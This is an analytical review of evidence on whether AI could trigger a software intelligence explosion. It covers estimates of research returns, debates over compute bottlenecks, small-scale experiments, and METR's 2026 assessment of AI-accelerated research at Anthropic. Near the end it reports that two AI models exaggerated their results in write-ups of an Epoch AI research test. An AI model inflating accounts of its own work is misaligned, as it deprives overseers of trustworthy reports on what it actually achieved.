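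The meaning of this shortfall depends on which loop it describes. If r itself were 5 to 10 times below 1, it would be between 0.1 and 0.2, which is lower than every estimate for software and even lower than the figures for the US economy. If the shortfall describes research at AI companies today, where people still do essential parts of the work, r could still be above 1 once AI does everything. Research labour cannot rise in proportion to software efficiency while a fixed number of people have to direct and correct the AI systems.

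Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI implies a length of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length in OpenAI's own records.

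This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone. It is much weaker evidence about r, because task length measures how close AI is to taking over the research, not how quickly ideas get harder to find. The measure is also strict, since it counts an agent that needs one correction as a failure even if it saved the researcher most of an afternoon. Naam accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable.

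The trend in OpenAI's records may matter more than the level. The tasks that METR finds models can complete have recently doubled in length about every three months, and at that rate a 16-fold gap would close in a year. But OpenAI's result for July was about the same as its average for all seven months. Researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some progress. If they did not, the models' reliability on real research was improving far more slowly than their performance on benchmarks.

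Naam's description of a runaway loop is also stricter than the growth equation. He distinguishes a runaway loop, which has accelerating returns, from AI research that still faces diminishing returns. In the growth equation, a loop can accelerate despite diminishing returns if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh them, as in the example with r = 2.

Chan and colleagues were not replying to Naam, but they agree with him that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion. They think newer systems are probably getting close to that level, and cite Cunningham and colleagues in support. Naam stresses that Anthropic's records show AI completing no research tasks with full autonomy, while Chan and colleagues stress that the share it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

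In his introduction to the post, Smith said he was agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the answer matters much in practice, since he expects AI to be superhuman at most things soon, with or without an intelligence explosion.

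## Whether finding new ideas needs more computing power

The self-improving loop speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1. That threshold assumes that extra AI researchers always add to progress, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, progress might keep accelerating, or a shortage of experiments might limit it to a few times its previous pace.

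### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson applied a standard one to AI research:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The exponent ρ measures how well one input can replace the other.

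The case of ρ = −1 is the easiest to picture. Suppose each advance takes a month of thinking and then a month of experiments. Unlimited researchers could cut the thinking time to nothing, but the month of experiments would remain, so progress could at most double. When ρ is negative but closer to zero, researchers can make up for more of the missing experiments and the ceiling is higher. With K fixed at 1, the formula gives these values for the pace:

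| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to compute and labour, which Davidson assumed to be ½ each. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6.

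A ceiling would eventually stop the loop from accelerating. Once labour is so abundant that adding more hardly raises Y, the company is in the same position as one with a fixed human staff, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu prove a version of this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* With ρ below zero and compute fixed, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

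### Davidson's case that the limit is weak

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4, from US manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end. Davidson thinks such estimates are weak evidence about AI research.

Estimates of ρ are uncertain partly because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Doubling the labour in the formula gives a pace of 1.33 if ρ is −1 and 1.40 if ρ is −0.2. Measurements in that range can hardly distinguish the two values, but the maximum pace, however much labour is added, is 2 with the first and 32 with the second.

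The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times, which is about the maximum speedup the manufacturing estimate implies for an unlimited number of ordinary researchers.

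Davidson's main argument is that a company with abundant researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models, stop unpromising ones early and make every program involved more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range is an informed judgement, and nobody has measured it.

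Davidson also argues that the number of experiments would grow as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability and twice as many AI researchers. K and L then both double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Better software does not let developers run more of these experiments if they use the computing power it saves to train more capable models. Later ideas may also take more experiments to find, which would slow progress at a company that already ran its experiments as efficiently as possible.

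Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. That supply was therefore enough for fewer and fewer experiments of near-frontier size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

That history is weaker evidence than it seems. Research staff grew quickly over the same period, and part of the measured progress required no new ideas because it came from the Transformer's advantage growing as models got larger. Josephson (2025) adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such experiments may be large enough to show which ideas will work at full scale, but only companies with a lot of compute can run many of them.

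Davidson concluded that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but could well block it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. The value of ρ could matter quite early, though. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace increases 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0.

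### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how well labour can replace compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per employee, and much more if compute and labour are good substitutes.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ), measures how strongly compute per employee responds to the price of compute relative to wages. If that relative price halves, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ. When compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise research output only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is above 1.

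Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that halving the relative price of compute increases compute per employee sixfold. Compute had become far cheaper, and companies had responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it. By this measure, labour and compute can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. Training runs had grown so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Companies did not respond by relying more on people. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers cannot raise the pace of research above today's without extra experiments.

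The estimates therefore allow anything from no limit to no speed-up. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the estimate that uses raw compute and implies no limit. But they argue that adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right measure.

The data on research compute are particularly poor. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company and year, so they estimated it as one-third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure, the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The close fit of their equation does not make the estimate more reliable, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

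Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the same wrong ratio for every year would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would affect it.

The first estimate also varies with the method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace. Its margin of error includes 1. Each estimate uses at most 27 observations.

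Both authors later contributed to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive. It also says that nobody knows whether larger training runs mean that experiments need more compute. The two estimates differ in what they assume about this.

### A threefold cut in the returns

Later in 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this kind of data could not settle the question. Counts of papers about language models omit ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. Counts of a company's staff and chips omit academic research. For software efficiency, researchers have little more than an average growth rate. Economists designed the growth equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas the AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

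Ho and Whitfill nevertheless made a rough calculation for OpenAI since late 2022. Compute (K) grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff (L) about 2.3-fold, and compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending. If a company spends its money where it helps most, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes. Total research input is then K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), which grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r was about 0.95.

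That figure applies when compute and labour grow together. If only labour grows, doubling it multiplies research input by the cube root of 2, or 1.26, so the returns that matter for the loop are a third of r, or about 0.3. The same correction reduces Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the loop would slow down in every case. These results assume ρ is zero, where there is no ceiling. A negative ρ would make the slowdown worse.

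Forethought also lowered its estimate of r to allow for a fixed stock of chips, but only from 4 to 3. Dividing by three at that step, and keeping the later adjustments in proportion, would give a final r of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The comparison is rough because the two calculations measure research effort differently, but changing only the treatment of compute is enough to change whether the estimate implies that progress accelerates.

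Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute applies here too. If more efficient software multiplies the number of useful experiments as well as the number of researchers, the threefold cut is unnecessary. The disagreement is again about whether small experiments are good enough.

AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments, and a simple count of labour and compute leaves this out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently found AI labour worth the chips it used. But the share probably started out very small, so its growth does not show how much compute the company could move from experiments to AI labour before a lack of experiments held it back.

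### How much compute past ideas took

Records of individual discoveries give more direct evidence. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he tried to add up the compute behind all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many algorithmic innovations took very little computing power to develop. If regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs.

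Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of these still required many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory needed for training across chips, used hardware with about six times the capacity of eight H100s.

The compute used in experiments for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. This fits the sceptic's view that later ideas need larger experiments.

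But the training compute of notable models grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The experiments therefore shrank by almost half each year relative to the models they were meant to improve. That supports Davidson's view that researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than frontier training runs. The growth in the experiments' compute may also reflect the hardware researchers had more than what they needed, since those with more powerful hardware tended to run larger experiments.

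Barnett calculated that if the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less computing than the largest training runs of 2025 used. A leading company whose stock of chips stopped growing could run many projects of that size, though fewer each year if later ideas kept requiring more computing power.

Barnett's totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. He could not include secret innovations at closed companies, and he gave minor improvements the same weight as the Transformer. If most good ideas come after dozens of failures that each used a lot of compute, his figures greatly understate how much research depends on compute.

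### Whether the best ideas need scale

Weighting innovations by their importance makes compute look more essential. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gains of several well-known innovations and asked whether each helped at every scale or mainly in large models. Those that helped mainly in large models gave much larger gains, including 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones. Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which helped at every scale, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

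Josephson, who worked on the study, suggested that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He concluded that a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem, because the largest advances required a lot of compute to develop and test.

The 99% comes from comparing the multiples directly. On a logarithmic scale, the study's figures give a share of about 86 to 89%. Gundlach and colleagues classified some of the innovations differently, but their experiments produced a similar share, 88%.

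An idea that becomes more valuable with scale may still take little compute to discover. Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate for the Transformer from the original paper, where the smaller model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and matched or beat a translation system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. An experiment on one machine was thus enough to show a more than 20-fold advantage. Researchers could see that the Transformer was better with far less compute than they needed to benefit fully from it.

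Other ideas do look bad in small tests. Sanderson and colleagues trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model with and without several of the innovations, and measured how much faster or slower each version reached a given loss. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
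| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention computes attention while moving less data in the chip's memory. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, which mainly makes the finished model faster to run.

Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have rejected the last two changes. But roughly doubling the model's size removed most of their penalty, so a modest increase in scale would have shown the trend. The gains from the supposedly scale-independent changes also shrank in the larger model, which suggests that small experiments can exaggerate an idea's value as well as hide it.

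Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the experiments did not reach a scale at which sparse or multi-query attention made training more efficient. One result is also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention achieved a clearly lower loss than the baseline, which should give a value above 1 by the study's definition, but the reported value is 0.96.

### Ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones

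AI developers often find that an improvement in a small model disappears in a large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a major reason why pretraining research has become so expensive. It cites a survey which found that predictions based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable, and another paper that describes a "scaling gap" between small experiments and production systems. Later researchers corrected Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, which was wrong partly because it relied on results from small models.

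Lourie and colleagues then tested whether small models were uninformative or researchers had been using them badly. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a curve to the results and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

The number of combinations of settings tried at each model size mattered more than any other factor examined. With 4 or 16 combinations, the results formed no usable curve. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are hard to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore think one design is better than another when it just had luckier settings.

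This supports Davidson's argument more than the sceptic's. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs take less than 256 GPU-hours. The work is repetitive and easy to automate, and AI researchers could do a lot of it with few chips. Lourie and colleagues used their approach to study where normalisation should go in a Transformer. They found that normalising before each layer worked better as models grew, which had taken the field years to learn.

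The researchers were less optimistic about exact predictions. Extending a curve far beyond the data magnifies small errors, so they recommended using small models to understand how a design behaves rather than to predict a much larger model's loss. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they knew the answer to the normalisation question in advance. They also expected research on training data to require different methods, and better data may account for much of recent progress.

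### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment. Researchers could separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They could test how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. Most directly, a company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team discovers.

Researchers have since made progress on the first two. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new data with old and new training recipes is a small version of the first. Gundlach and colleagues, and more recently Lourie and colleagues, have studied how methods behave as models grow, though at scales far below the frontier. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that a full test would require enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

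Nobody appears to have published a trial that assigns budgets at random. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed such a trial as something they would like AI companies to do. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

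That survey would show how much each input matters now but would provide little evidence about a ceiling. A manager would have to distinguish a 33% speed-up from a 40% one to tell ρ = −1 from ρ = −0.2. Asking about a staff 100 times larger would separate the two values clearly, but no manager has experience of that.

AI agents make much larger changes possible. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. To estimate ρ, they would also have to vary the amount of AI labour separately, for instance by changing the number of agents.

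Related studies have examined how agents use their budgets, but none separates the effect of labour from that of compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 when the agent and model stayed the same. The extra compute may not have caused the better scores, because an agent may continue for longer when its search is going well. In *ResearchGym* (2026), most gains came early and levelled off after about nine hours. By then the agents were short of good ideas but still had compute left, and they spent their time on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

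*MLS-Bench* (2026) is directly relevant to Davidson's claim that AI researchers could choose experiments better. In the standard version of its pretraining tasks, an agent could train a 345-million-parameter model three times. In another version, the agent could divide the compute from two of those runs among experiments of any size. Four of the five agents did worse in the second version. The exception, GPT-5.4, used little of the compute it could divide, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. These models date from early 2026, so the result is stronger evidence about how hard it is to choose good experiments than about what later systems can do.

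In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still left experiment compute out of its model, though it noted that this compute could be a strong complement to labour and so limit progress.

### If spending on compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen if compute were the only input that mattered. Their model uses the same growth equation as the self-improving loop, but with experiment compute in place of research labour. Once growth has settled down, this gives

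growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways: training compute grows more slowly, and so does efficiency. Suppose λ/β is 1 and both training and experiment compute quadruple every year. Efficiency also quadruples, so effective compute grows 16-fold each year. If training and experiment compute only double each year, efficiency doubles too, and effective compute grows fourfold. Any given proportional increase in effective compute then takes twice as long.

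The forecast applies this to METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's compute grew at almost the same rate. Under the company's own spending projections, compute growth would continue at a similar pace until about 2028 and then slow. In the model, AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the remaining progress would take place after compute growth slows.

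Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this evidence decisive. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

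This check concerns the benefit of training larger models. It does not test the model's assumption that experiment compute determines how fast researchers find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing when compute slows. In that version, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave labour two-thirds of the weight in research, whereas Ho and Whitfill had given two-thirds to compute. Using Ho and Whitfill's weights would bring the result closer to 50%. This version does not cover the case where AI systems rapidly multiply research labour.

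More recent data fit the link between compute and time horizons less well. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three months. For the old relationship to hold, compute would also have had to double about every three months, or grow 16-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year. A single company's stock can grow faster than the world's, and reinforcement learning may have raised time horizons in a way the model does not include. But the gap is large enough to suggest that growth in compute was not the only thing raising time horizons.

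## Anthropic's faster progress in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders had learned about AI speeding up research inside leading AI companies mostly from the companies themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let outside evaluators examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI assistance explained most of the acceleration.

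The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data.

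METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

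Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. The result is slightly more credible because the evaluators had not expected a marked acceleration. They thought that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, it would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Most of the staff on the project came to accept the doubling, although they still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

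### The benchmark estimate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that the AECI combines Anthropic's internal tests with public ones, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the later trend at 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

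The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a change in its slope understates the change in how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep would mean growth of almost 80-fold a year (10^1.9).

The 95% interval accounts only for random variation. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4. METR said this gap might arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3.

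The estimate also rose as newer models entered the data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 when it later released Haiku 5.5. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's estimate of 1.9 includes unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October. A real and continuing acceleration would raise the estimate, but so would a few high scores at the end of a short series. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are other versions of models that Anthropic released on the same dates, in which case they add little independent evidence.

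Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

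### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which, taken literally, is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so it is one of the hardest numbers in the assessment to check.

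Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* series that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

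Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Claude models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Rating errors alone can't easily explain such a steep rise, but the estimate measures who does the work and doesn't show how much faster the work goes.

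Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up threefold on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed the models only the earlier part of the session and asked for the next step. A Claude model that knew how the session ended then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. The test shows improvement, but it does not show that Claude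 has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision.

Staff reported the largest effects. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model estimated a gain of about 12-fold, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in Slack polls and a gain in individual productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

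Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows why the definition of a productivity gain matters. Under one strict definition, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work, including meetings, reading and thinking, in each hour. The author thought in April that a fourfold gain in this sense was very unlikely.

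Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a high figure by reasoning in the opposite direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress.

1. Effective compute grows through both better methods and more training compute. If each had contributed half of the growth and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.
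2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute keeps to its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement depends heavily on the second step. Ho and Whitfill's spending figures gave labour only a third of the weight. With that weight, research labour would have to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8- to 27-fold, and by more if ideas are getting scarcer. Either labour can substitute for experiments more easily than those figures suggest, or AI has raised research labour more than the staff believe, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

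Cotra's estimate also shows diminishing returns during a period of rapid progress. Ten times as much research labour only doubles overall progress, and the labour has to keep increasing to maintain that gain.

### Less compute per model, more compute for research

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling rules, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while the largest training runs of 2025 took more. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

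The two statements are compatible because they concern different uses of the same chips. The figure of 10²⁶ covers the training of the finished model. It excludes the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train that model, including tests of ideas that failed.

Suppose a tenth of the compute a company uses for research and development each year goes to the final training run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. A new method that halves the compute needed for that run saves only 5% of the year's total. But the company may have needed most of the other 90% to find the method. An outsider who looked only at the finished model would see more capability from less compute and might conclude that chips had become less important.

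So Kaplan's figures are evidence against the idea that progress now depends mainly on ever larger training runs. Progress could still depend on the supply of chips, since a company with plenty of AI researchers could be limited mainly by how many experiments it can run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes large-scale research progress as depending mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results.

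Kaplan also published data on where the gains came from. The table covers four OpenAI models. Its figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed, so nearly all of that improvement came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

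METR looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the individual bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if METR is right, progress could slow soon after those 12 months, particularly if AI labour keeps growing much faster than the number of chips.

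### Inventing a method without help

AI systems did much worse at inventing something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

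In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged both results and rejected them.

Anthropic's most favourable example comes from AI safety research on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

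These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic staff told the evaluators that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people and has done little fully autonomous work so far. An assistant that writes and runs experiments quickly can double a team's pace even if it contributes no good ideas. Epoch AI's test involved only one method and Kirgis and colleagues' study only two questions, so neither gives a reliable success rate. Together they suggest that people were still making most of the inventions in mid-2026.

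Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that ideas like the Transformer and mixture-of-experts arrive years apart, and that most progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. If so, AI could speed up the refinement of existing methods while the next large idea takes as long as ever. Anthropic accepts that progress might stall in this way, and that only a replacement for the Transformer might restart it, but considers this unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off yet.

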